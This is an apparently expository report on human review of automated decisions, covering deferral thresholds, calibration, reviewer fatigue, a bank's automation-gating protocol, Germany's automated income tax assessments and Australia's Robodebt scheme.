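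People may also know things that never reach the router. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a certain type of application. In half of them, the loan officer knows the local market and is right 98% of the time. In the other half, the officer is right only 50% of the time. The officer's average is 74%, so a router that can't tell the two halves apart should never defer, and the team is right 80% of the time. If the router could tell them apart, it would defer only when the officer knows the market, and the team would be right 89% of the time.

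Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. The router must pick out the cases where the person is better, and this gets harder as the person's expertise becomes more fine-grained. They point out that a router which captured all of that expertise might make the person unnecessary. When the person relies on information that the system can't observe, some loss is generally unavoidable. Asking the person about every case and combining their answer with the system's would use that information, but the organisation would save no reviews.

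Trial and error is a slow way to get around the problem. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) study a machine that advises a person and learns from the results. If each has access to the other's information and way of deciding, one case can provide evidence about many ways of advising. Otherwise, the machine may in the worst case have to try each way separately, so doubling the number of ways doubles the number of cases needed to reach a given average performance.

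### Reviewers who tire or adapt

A reviewer's error rate can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. They built a router that uses the time of day and whether the person's recent answers were right.

Mou and colleagues tested a router that takes time into account on small photographs of subjects such as cats and lorries, using simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Compared with a router that ignored time, it raised the team's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

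Most of the gain came from knowing how reviewers' performance usually changes over time. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so an organisation that knows when its reviewers tire could get much of the benefit by routing cases according to the time. Feedback mattered more when a person departed from the usual pattern. But the router receives only the answers to cases it has deferred, so if it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it can't detect that the reviewer has recovered.

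Routing can make people worse at deciding the cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that when a class was rare in the training data, three deferral methods sent people a disproportionate share of cases from it. With one set of galaxy photographs, removing training examples of a single class could make it account for about 90% of the deferred cases.

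They then asked 226 people to sort 150 photographs each into smooth and non-smooth galaxies. When half the photographs showed smooth galaxies, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. This fell to 62% when 90% of the photographs showed smooth galaxies, and rose to 79% when 10% did. People also classified non-smooth galaxies less accurately when those were in the majority. They seemed to distrust long runs of the same answer. In the lopsided sets, the longer the run before they switched, the more likely the switch was to be wrong.

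The participants were paid volunteers who got no feedback and did not know that the mix was lopsided, so professionals might do better. The mix of deferred cases may also be less lopsided in practice. In a set of chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed the rare condition, the methods were set to defer 10% of images overall and deferred 38% to 48% of the rare cases. If the test images had the same mix, about one deferred image in seven would have shown the condition.

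Still, the experiment is evidence against treating h as a fixed property of the reviewer. With L = 100 and c = 5, the fall in h from 72% to 62% raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.43. A bank that measures h for its officers on a balanced test set and then sends them an unbalanced caseload will start with the wrong threshold.

### Asking about part of a case

So far the person has taken over the whole case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, instead let a language model assess every factor and ask a person about only a few. In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking about a factor is

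(effect on the outcome)² × (variation in human scores that the AI can't predict)

Suppose a model rates the clarity of every scientific paper two points too high but ranks the papers exactly as reviewers do. Subtracting two points corrects the ratings, so there's no point in asking a person about clarity. If the model gives every paper nearly the same mark for originality, while reviewers rate some papers higher and others lower, a person's view is much more useful.

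Tan and colleagues tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided reviewing into ten aspects and predicted each paper's average score on a ten-point scale. Predictions based on aspect scores from GPT-5-mini, an inexpensive and now outdated model, were off by about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, slightly better than the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten without the AI. When asked directly for a verdict, the model recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected.

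However, Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, so the reviewers had considered the whole paper, not just three aspects. As a partial check, they predicted the scores that other reviewers gave the same paper. Three aspects still provided 89% to 94% of the improvement that all ten brought over the AI alone. It is unknown whether reviewers would save time, since they would still have to read the paper.

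The method chose evidence for the claims, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed checklist of those three aspects would have done just as well. It never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it and a factor that hardly varies can't improve the predictions. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation decide in advance which factors, such as ethics or legal compliance, a person must always assess. In their data, always having a person assess ethics added one question per paper and hardly changed the accuracy.

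### When the probabilities are wrong

All these calculations need a believable value for p. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, when it gives a 10% chance of error, it should be wrong in about one in ten cases. Language models often don't state a probability, so a common substitute is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree.

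Saketos and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times. Agreement among the answers helped predict whether they were right on school maths problems, but was nearly useless on medical exam questions. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, one small model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. A system that treated full agreement as certainty would never defer those questions to a person, even though the error rates of 21% and 32% are far above the 9% threshold in the first example. In the study's simulations on the medical questions, treating agreement as a calibrated probability led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method, which learned the error rates from the expert's corrections.

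A threshold can be useful even if the probabilities are inaccurate, provided that more confident answers are more often right. Doku shows that raising the threshold is guaranteed not to make the automated decisions less accurate if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. Suppose a model is right on 92% of the cases where its confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9, but on only 85% of those above 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 then sends the cases it handles best to people and lowers the accuracy of the automated decisions to 85%.

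This can easily happen when the world changes. One of Doku's tests used film ratings and based confidence on how much past data the system had. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training data, choosing cases by this measure worked no better than choosing them at random. A lender could have the same problem with customers who have long, spotless records from before a recession. Measures that accounted for how recent the data were, or for disagreement among several models, helped but did not fully solve the problem.

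Even perfect calibration isn't enough to divide work safely between a person and a model. Kenny Peng and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem about this. Nalisnick and colleagues summarise it as showing that, apart from trivial rules such as always following the same predictor, no fixed rule for combining the calibrated confidences of two or more predictors is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst of them.

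Suppose a loan officer and a model each assign 90% confidence to their answers in half the cases and 60% in the rest. The bank follows the answer with the higher confidence. In the 40 cases where their confidence is equal, they give the same answer.

| Who is 90% sure | Cases | Officer right | Model right | Bank right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the officer | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
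| Only the model | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 | 70 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. The officer is right in 45 of the 50 cases where the officer feels sure and in 30 of the other 50, and the model has the same record. Yet the bank makes fewer correct decisions by following whichever is surer than by relying on either one alone. Following the less sure one would give 80 correct decisions here, but it could be the worse policy in other cases with the same percentages. Combining the two can still help, but the theorem means that the bank needs records of how the officer and the model do on the same cases, which is the data that learning to defer requires.

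### Costs and outcomes that nobody has recorded

The cost of a review is fairly easy to find from salaries and time sheets, but the cost of a mistake is often a guess. In the first example, where reviewers err 4% of the time, the threshold is 0.14 if a mistake costs $50 and 0.065 if it costs $200.

The threshold for automatic refusal also depends on whose costs are counted. In the benefits example, a wrong refusal cost 400 because the calculation included the harm to the applicant. A lender that counted only its own lost profit of, say, 40 would refuse automatically from q = 0.75 instead of 0.975. An analyst could cause this change by taking the cost from the lender's accounts, without anyone deciding to treat applicants more harshly.

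Missing outcomes cause a different problem. In the set-up that Saketos and colleagues study, the system gets feedback on the model's answer only when an expert reviews it. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on some type of question, and the system should defer to the expert unless the model is right at least 75% of the time. The first four reviewed answers have a 13% chance of all being correct. A system that relied only on those four answers would estimate the model's accuracy at 100% and stop deferring, so it would get no further feedback to correct the estimate.

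Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the results so far. In a run of 100,000 queries, four correct answers out of four give a lower limit of only 3%. Without a queue, the system would need 49 correct answers in a row before it stopped deferring that type of question. They prove that, apart from minor factors, no method can have a better worst case. But they assume the expert is always right, and a reviewer who confirmed the model's mistakes would lead the system to rely on the model.

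### What the costs leave out

Some reasons for keeping a person have little to do with any single case. If a bank automates 95% of its lending decisions, each one may be justified on cost, but in ten years it may have nobody who knows how to assess a loan. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a protocol to take account of such losses. They work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, though the protocol isn't official bank policy. It scores a job from 0 to 1 on four risks and puts it through a series of gates:

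| Gate | To pass | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Saving of at least 15% | Keep the person |
| Loss of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully write down | Below 0.70 | Keep the person |
| Loss of resilience, including manual backup | Below 0.70 | Keep the person |
| Regulatory exposure, including legal duties and the cost of reversing the change | Below 0.70 | AI acts, a person supervises |
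| Loss of trust among customers and staff | Below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI acts, a person supervises |

Each risk score is itself a weighted average. For tacit knowledge, 40% of the score depends on how hard the job is to write down, 30% on how hard the knowledge would be to rebuild and 30% on how much damage errors do.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues applied the gates to four invented job profiles. Each had an assumed saving of 50%, so a calculation based on savings alone would have led to automating all four. Only invoice entry passed every gate. Reviewing software architecture scored 0.80 on tacit knowledge and sorting technical incidents scored 0.82 on resilience, so both stayed with people. Coaching managers scored 0.83 on trust, so AI could only assist.

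The gates cover factors that pL and c leave out, but averaging can hide facts that should be decisive. The regulatory score gives 40% to the consequences for customers, 40% to audits, legal duties and past sanctions, and 20% to the cost of bringing people back. A job that affects no customers and involves no credit decisions or sensitive data can therefore score at most 0.60, so it would pass the legal gate even if a regulation required a person to do it.

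Reversibility also has little effect on the regulatory score. In a British loan-approval example, a reversal cost of €200,000 contributes only 0.08 to a score of 0.85. The score stops rising once the reversal cost reaches €500,000, so a change that would cost €50 million to undo scores no higher than one that would cost €500,000. Elsewhere, a loan-approval job with no manual backup scores 0.61 on resilience and passes the resilience gate.

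Nobody has yet validated the scores. The lab set the weights and thresholds by consensus, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues had no results yet from a study comparing the protocol's answers with past automation decisions. They report that the thresholds could be at least 14% higher without changing three of the four example outcomes, so those outcomes don't depend on the exact threshold, though they could still be wrong. They also haven't measured whether two analysts would describe the same job the same way, even though several of the 40 inputs are 1-to-5 ratings of things like the effect on team morale.

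The gates are more useful as a list of questions than as a calculation. A legal duty to involve a person belongs among the hard legal rules at the start of the pipeline, where a low score on something else can't cancel it out. Manual backup is easier to test than to score, because the bank can switch the system off for a day and see whether its staff can still process loans.

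## Full automation of income tax assessments in Germany

A legal duty to involve a person can also depend on the individual case. Since 1 January 2017, German tax offices have been able to issue an income tax assessment, the notice that fixes how much tax somebody owes, without anyone having read the return, unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. Staff were becoming scarce, and the federal audit office writes in *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über Maßnahmen zur Stärkung der Einnahmenbasis* (Bundesrechnungshof, 2025) that lawmakers wanted computers to process returns entirely. In 2024 computers settled only about one case in six without an official, although income tax seems well suited to automation because the law sets the rates and allowances in advance and much of the rest is arithmetic.

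### From the return to the assessment

An employee usually files through ELSTER, the tax authorities' online system. *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025) reports that 81.1% of income tax returns arrived electronically in 2024, up from 76.6% in 2022. Taxpayers now keep most receipts and send them in only if the tax office asks. Software calculates the tax from the figures in the return and runs the case through a risk management system.

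*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2020) describes this system. A filter searches the tax return for signs that the state might lose tax. If it finds none, the computer can issue the assessment. If it finds something, such as a type of income the person has never declared or a figure far from last year's, it sends the case to an official with a note about what to check. Officials generally deal only with the points in the note.

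Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, give three ways for a return to reach an official:

- the filter flags a risk;
- the system selects the return at random;
- the taxpayer makes an entry in a free-text field meant for this purpose.

The free-text field lets taxpayers get a person involved before the decision, whatever the filter's result. They might explain, for example, why a spare room counts as an office even though the tax office rejected the claim last year. A language model read the free text in the loan pipeline described earlier, but letting a model both read this entry and settle the case would defeat the purpose of the field.

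But taxpayers can use the field only if they know about it. Baden-Württemberg's finance ministry says in *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026) that the law does not require their consent to automated processing. Taxpayers can read about this processing in general data protection information on the tax offices' websites.

The field matters because the filter looks for lost tax, while a tax office must also consider facts that favour the taxpayer, as the parliamentary research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), points out. If an employee forgets to claim the cost of travelling to work, the state loses nothing, so a filter of this kind is unlikely to flag the return. An attentive official might see that the employee lives 40 kilometres from work and notice the missing claim.

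### Secret criteria

The Fiscal Code forbids the authorities to publish details of the risk system if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. For example, if people knew that the system ignored claims for work expenses below €1,500, many with no work expenses might claim €1,490.

But secrecy also means that a taxpayer whose return goes to an official every year may never learn why. European data protection law gives people a right to see data about themselves, but the Fiscal Code impedes using that right to investigate the risk system (Braun Binder 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*). Outsiders can't check whether the filter flags some occupations too often or misses obvious tricks. Even the share of cases that each state automates is confidential unless the state agrees to publish it.

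People outside the administration have not agreed on what kind of system Germany uses. An undated overview from the University of Antwerp describes German tax assessments as fully automated with machine-learning algorithms since 2017. Braun Binder, whom the overview cites, wrote more cautiously that risk management systems are "presumably" based on AI.

In November 2025, according to opposition members of Baden-Württemberg's parliament, the state's finance minister said that AI systems were already processing 18% of income tax returns. They asked which AI he meant, and in January 2026 his ministry replied that no AI was processing the returns. The 18% was the share of all cases in 2025 that the system had processed fully automatically, using risk management that did not involve AI. Tax offices did use AI for research and for summarising or translating public information.

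The ministry's answer is likely more reliable than the Antwerp overview, and it fits the auditors' account. The auditors describe working groups of federal and state officials who adjust the risk rules and decide how to cover risks that the filter has missed. People therefore seem to maintain the rules, though they may have statistical help. If an analyst used past cases to choose the cut-off for a rule, the ministry could still truthfully say that no AI processed the returns. The ministry's answer also covers only one state, although the states develop much of their tax software together.

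If the system uses written rules, an auditor with access to them can trace why a return was or wasn't flagged. A model trained on past cases may not allow this, so the auditor would depend more on measuring its errors. Both kinds of system can miss a type of error that nobody has thought of or that past officials never caught.

### Random cases that officials barely checked

Random selection is meant to find such errors. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code requires the system to send enough randomly chosen cases to officials for a comprehensive check, which must go beyond any points the filter has flagged. Rhineland-Palatinate selected 3% of cases at first, then cut this to 2% from the 2018 tax year, in line with the other states. The state makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is at least 26,000 cases.

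The state's auditors re-examined 488 randomly selected assessments and found that officials had handled 293 of them, or 60%, inadequately. Sometimes they had misapplied the law, and sometimes they hadn't established the facts. Officials asked for more information in only one case in five. Even when a return looked doubtful, they often failed to check simple facts such as the distance to work or the number of days the person commuted. Overall, they had set the tax more than €175,000 too low.

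The auditors saw no difference in thoroughness between the random cases and those where officials only had to work through the filter's notes. This undermines the test. Suppose 5% of the 26,000 random returns, or 1,300, contain a kind of error that the filter doesn't recognise. Officials who check only the points the filter flagged will find none of these errors, and the filter will appear to have missed nothing. Most of the analyses used to improve the system rely on the random cases, so poor checking in Rhineland-Palatinate could also distort decisions for the whole country.

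These findings measure the work of officials and don't show how often automatic assessments are wrong. The state tax office objected that most of the cases predated staff training on the subject. It reported that officials had since begun to change more of the returns they checked. But auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar problems, so the problems were probably not limited to one state.

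The auditors suggested that managers sign off on the random cases. Bavaria's finance ministry considered special quality teams like those in North Rhine-Westphalia, but rejected them because there was no evidence from across the states that they improved the work. The Bavarian audit office replied in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (ORH, 2025) that there could hardly be such evidence when only one state had the teams. Bavaria instead raised the subject at training courses and a managers' meeting. By June 2025 its auditors considered their concerns largely addressed, but they gave no new error rate.

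Another problem is how the tax authorities sort cases into three risk classes. According to the campaign group Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit (2022), an algorithm sorts the cases and puts those without a detected risk in class 3, where computers process almost all of them. But *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2021) criticised a classification by staff, who had to look at the complete case without clear criteria. The system saves little work if an official has to study the whole case to decide how closely it should be checked.

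### Where the law draws the line

Germany has separate codes of procedure for tax, social benefits and general administration. When parliament allowed fully automated tax assessments in 2016, it also allowed automation under the other two codes. The rules for tax and general administration differ considerably, and Bavaria later adopted a third approach for its own authorities.

| | Fiscal Code, section 155(4) | Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Bavarian Digital Act, article 5(2) |
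|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Tax assessments | General administrative decisions | General administrative decisions in Bavaria |
| Is a further legal provision needed? | No | Yes | No |
| Is discretion excluded? | Not expressly | Yes, as is any margin of appreciation | No |
| When does a person step in? | When the individual case gives a reason | The section doesn't say | Authorities must offer advice and hearings in non-digital form |

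A margin of appreciation is some freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met, whereas discretion concerns the outcome. Courts review this judgement only to a limited extent. The usual example is an examiner's view of how good an answer is.

Section 35a allows full automation only for types of decision that the legislature has approved in advance. So far there are only a few practical examples, including notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration. Section 155(4) allows tax assessments to be automated unless "the individual case" gives an official a reason to handle it. This is more flexible, because the authorities can automate more cases as the technology improves. But in practice many of the reasons for human handling come from the risk filter, so its secret criteria partly determine which cases can legally be automated.

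Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report an objection to using discretion as the boundary at all. Suppose a law says that a workshop must get a permit unless a "prevailing public interest" stands in the way. The authority has no discretion, because the answer follows once it has established whether such an interest prevails. It has no margin of appreciation either, because a court can review the whole question. Yet somebody still has to weigh the workshop's noise against the reasons for granting the permit.

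Some legal scholars would therefore read section 35a as excluding decisions of this kind too. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regret that nothing in the section's legislative history supports this reading. Without that reading, the main protection is that the legislature must approve automating that type of decision and could decline.

Conversely, a law may give an authority discretion, but the facts of a particular case may leave only one lawful choice. German lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero. For example, if a law allows a city to close unsafe buildings, the city probably has to close one where people are sleeping and the only exit is blocked. Some scholars think that an automated decision may be lawful in such a case. A program can act on a list of circumstances that always require closure, but if the building's condition isn't on the list, deciding that closure is the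 only lawful choice still takes judgement.

Internal guidelines are a borderline case. If a council tells its staff always to waive the fee for a first lost parking permit, a computer can easily apply that instruction, but the law still grants discretion.

The consequences of breaking section 35a also depend on discretion. If an authority automates a decision without the required legal provision, scholars tend to regard the decision as unlawful but not void, and the error may make no difference. If the decision called for discretion, the fault is more serious because nobody exercised it, and the decision may be void. Section 35a covers only full automation, so it doesn't prevent an authority from using software to advise an official who then makes a discretionary decision. However, the EU's Court of Justice has treated a credit score as a decision in itself when a bank relies heavily on it.

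Seven states have copied section 35a into their own laws. Bavaria's law of 2022 drops section 35a's restrictions and instead requires regular checks that the algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. People must also be able to easily find contact details for personal advice, information and hearings. In principle, Bavaria can automate decisions that section 35a would leave to a person, though European data protection law still limits it. This approach avoids the problems of defining discretion but depends more on the quality of the checks. The experience with random tax cases is a reason for caution about those checks. Income tax in Bavaria still follows the federal Fiscal Code.

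### Why the share is still low

The Fiscal Code barely restricts automation, and the share of income tax cases decided without human involvement has risen steadily. The figures for 2016 and 2019 come from Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, and the others from the Bundesregierung.

| Year | Share processed fully automatically |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.5% |
| 2019 | 10% |
| 2022 | 12.9% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |
| 2024 | 16.7% |

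From 2022 to 2024, the share of fully automated assessments grew by 1.9 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would not reach half until the early 2040s. Baden-Württemberg's 18% for 2025 is slightly above the national figure for 2024, which doesn't suggest a sudden jump.

Paper returns do little to explain why so few returns are processed automatically. Even if all automatically processed returns had been filed electronically, they would make up only about a fifth of electronic returns. Random selection for manual review removes another 2% of cases. The main reasons must be what the returns contain and what the tax office can check.

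A rule can be clear while the facts remain uncertain. Suppose employees may deduct 30 cents for each kilometre between home and work on every day they make the journey. Someone who lives 30 kilometres away and travels on 220 days can deduct €1,980, but if they worked from home more often and travelled on only 150 days, the right figure is €1,350. A computer can do both calculations instantly, but it lacks a reliable count of the days travelled.

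Bad data also creates unnecessary work. In almost 40% of the cases that Rhineland-Palatinate's auditors examined, the tax office had not recorded the taxpayer's figures correctly, often because they were in the wrong field. If the same rent appears in different fields from one year to the next, the filter may treat it as a new source of income. Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit cites a Bavarian audit of small businesses' accounts in which missing data triggered flags in well over half the cases, often wrongly.

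Some of the data exists but doesn't reach the right office in a usable form. One tax office works out each partner's share of a partnership's profit. As late as 2020, that office had to print the digital figures for the partners' home tax offices, where staff scanned them and entered them by hand. The authorities had been considering a direct connection since 2008. The federal and state governments have a joint programme for tax software, but by mid-2019 only 189 of its 364 finished products were in use in every state.

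New laws have also made automation harder. The Bundesrechnungshof criticised a tax break for building rental housing because its conditions could hardly be built into the risk system, so officials would have to process every claim. It also objected to the extra work from receipts that homeowners had to submit for energy-saving renovations. It advises considering digital processing when drafting a tax law. This would help, but if lawmakers choose conditions because a computer can check them, a tax break could leave out people it was meant for.

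Several current projects try to get better facts instead. *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun* (Pappelbaum, 2025) describes a trial in Kassel in which selected taxpayers receive an assessment without filing a return. The tax office already holds much of the relevant data on employees and pensioners. An association that helps employees with their tax supports the idea but warns of possible disadvantages for taxpayers. One obvious risk is that the office doesn't know about expenses nobody has reported to it.

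A new app lets people submit a return with one click. According to the Berliner Senat (2026), 60,709 people had signed up nationwide by 12 June 2026. That is less than 5% of the number of assessments Rhineland-Palatinate alone makes in a year.

The draft annual tax act for 2026 would require employers to supply much more data, to make most of the assessment process digital. The insurers' association GDV objects that this would shift work from tax offices to companies and increase employers' liability for wage tax.

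## Automated welfare debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australian employers report their workers' pay to the tax office. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used these figures to demand welfare payments back from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used fixed rules rather than AI. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

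### From checking a file to sending a demand

Income support in Australia depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients declared to the department. Employers reported each worker's total earnings and could give the whole financial year as the period of work. The two sets of figures could easily disagree without anyone cheating, because many recipients had irregular earnings and pay periods that didn't match the department's fortnights.

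The department had compared the figures for years before Robodebt. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen for large differences and strong signs of overpayment, according to the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). Robodebt kept the comparison but changed almost every step after it.

| Step | Before | Under Robodebt |
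|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year | A plan to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years |
| First contact | An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient | A letter told the recipient to explain the mismatch online |
| Finding missing evidence | The officer could require pay records from the employer | The recipient had to find it |
| If no explanation arrived | The officer still had to establish whether there was a debt | The system averaged the employer's figure and raised a debt |
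| Period covered | Usually one year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

The scheme shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to show that they didn't owe money. This was often difficult because the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

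In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not reply, according to an official summary of the Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some had probably moved house since claiming benefits, or no longer checked their online accounts. The rule for missing replies would therefore decide a large share of cases, possibly most.

Replying could also lead to a debt. If the letter gave the correct employer and total for the year, a recipient might reasonably confirm both. The system then averaged the total without having warned the recipient.

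### How averaging created debts

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Dividing this by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefit.

To see how this becomes a debt, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of income doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

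| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, making A$6,435. The person owes nothing.

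As with the German commuting deduction, the arithmetic is correct but a fact is missing. The employer's total doesn't show in which fortnights the person earned the money, which has to be established from evidence. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the same program would have assigned A$2,000 to each of the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. Exact dates would help less with a casual worker whose hours changed every week.

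Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Someone on the same benefit all year who earned an undeclared A$200 every second fortnight would have been overpaid A$50 13 times, or A$650 in total. Their average income would be A$100 a fortnight, which is too little to reduce the benefit, so the system would find no overpayment.

The Commission accepted that averaging could be legitimate when there was other evidence of a steady income, such as the recipient confirming that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Officers had used it this way before, but rarely. Robodebt used it without such evidence. The department had a clear warning a year before the scheme began, when its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount calculated manually. Some of those differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

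### Legality, harm and repayment

The Social Security Act based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the Act, advised that debts based on averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015, officials advised the minister, Scott Morrison, in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

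In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, concluded that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the period. The Federal Court made a similar declaration when the government settled a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019 and closed the scheme in June 2020.

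By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the system calculated debts and notified people. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Commission called removing people from the process "a key factor in the harm it did".

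The department could take the money from people's current benefits or tax refunds, and it used debt collectors. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme. The Commission knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from one of the letters. It was confident there had been more, but saw no reliable way to count them.

About half a million people were affected, by the estimate of Santow and Sacher (2026). The government and the courts dealt with the money in several steps:

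| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| Debts written off | A$1.751 billion |
| Payments in 2022 under the first class action settlement | About A$112 million |
| Compensation under the second settlement | A$475 million |

The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The first settlement had not taken account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which makes the average share A$3,800.

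The government expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion. The Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the second settlement.

### Would human review have prevented it?

Robodebt rested on an unlawful premise, used a bad proxy for fortnightly income and removed the officers who used to investigate. Imagining that the government had fixed only one of these problems makes them easier to separate.

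If parliament had made averaging lawful, including for past years, the person in the example would still have received a bill for A$5,850 because of which half of the year they had worked in. But asking parliament for such a law might have prevented the harm, since the Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition.

If the tax data had shown what each person earned in each fortnight, the program could have applied the Act's rule to actual income, and most cases would not have needed an officer. This would have removed the largest source of false debts, but some errors would have remained. For example, the online system sometimes failed to match an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice.

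Involving staff did not prevent averaging either time the department tried it. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff ran the scheme by hand. They too relied on the employer's figure when a recipient didn't reply, and the use of averaging rose dramatically. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned in early 2016 that the process could not provide all the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In 2017, after a press outcry, the minister responsible added a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts.

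That is lower than the 76% of early 2017, but the department had also changed other parts of the process, and the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. In any case, an officer who checks that the person hasn't replied and then approves the average will reach the same wrong answer as the program.

The old kind of review would have prevented many false debts, because officers could get pay records from employers. But at 20,000 files a year, they would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 mismatches. At full speed, the online system sent 20,000 notices a week. The department could have hired more officers, but its existing staff had probably already reviewed the files with the most money to recover. For many of the rest, a proper investigation might have cost more than it recovered, and the sensible decision would have been to leave them alone.

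Under Robodebt, missing evidence led to a demand for money. If the system had instead closed a case whenever it lacked fortnightly figures, it could not have raised a debt from an average alone, and the rule would have needed no reviewers. Some people who had been overpaid would have kept the money by ignoring the letter, and others would still have had the stress of searching for old payslips. The department could have sent the largest unexplained differences to officers, much as the German risk filter sends doubtful tax returns to an official.

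Appeals corrected individual debts but didn't stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them, and in March 2017 one member ruled that the practice was unlawful. The department did not appeal, but recalculated the debts in those cases and went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. The Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

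The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also examined the scheme in 2017 and reported that its debts were accurate, based on the available information. Officials had misled his office about the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

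### Reform of automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek a review, and departments would explain in plain language how they used automation. Departments would also make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who could have found Robodebt's averaging error by reading them. The Commission separately recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

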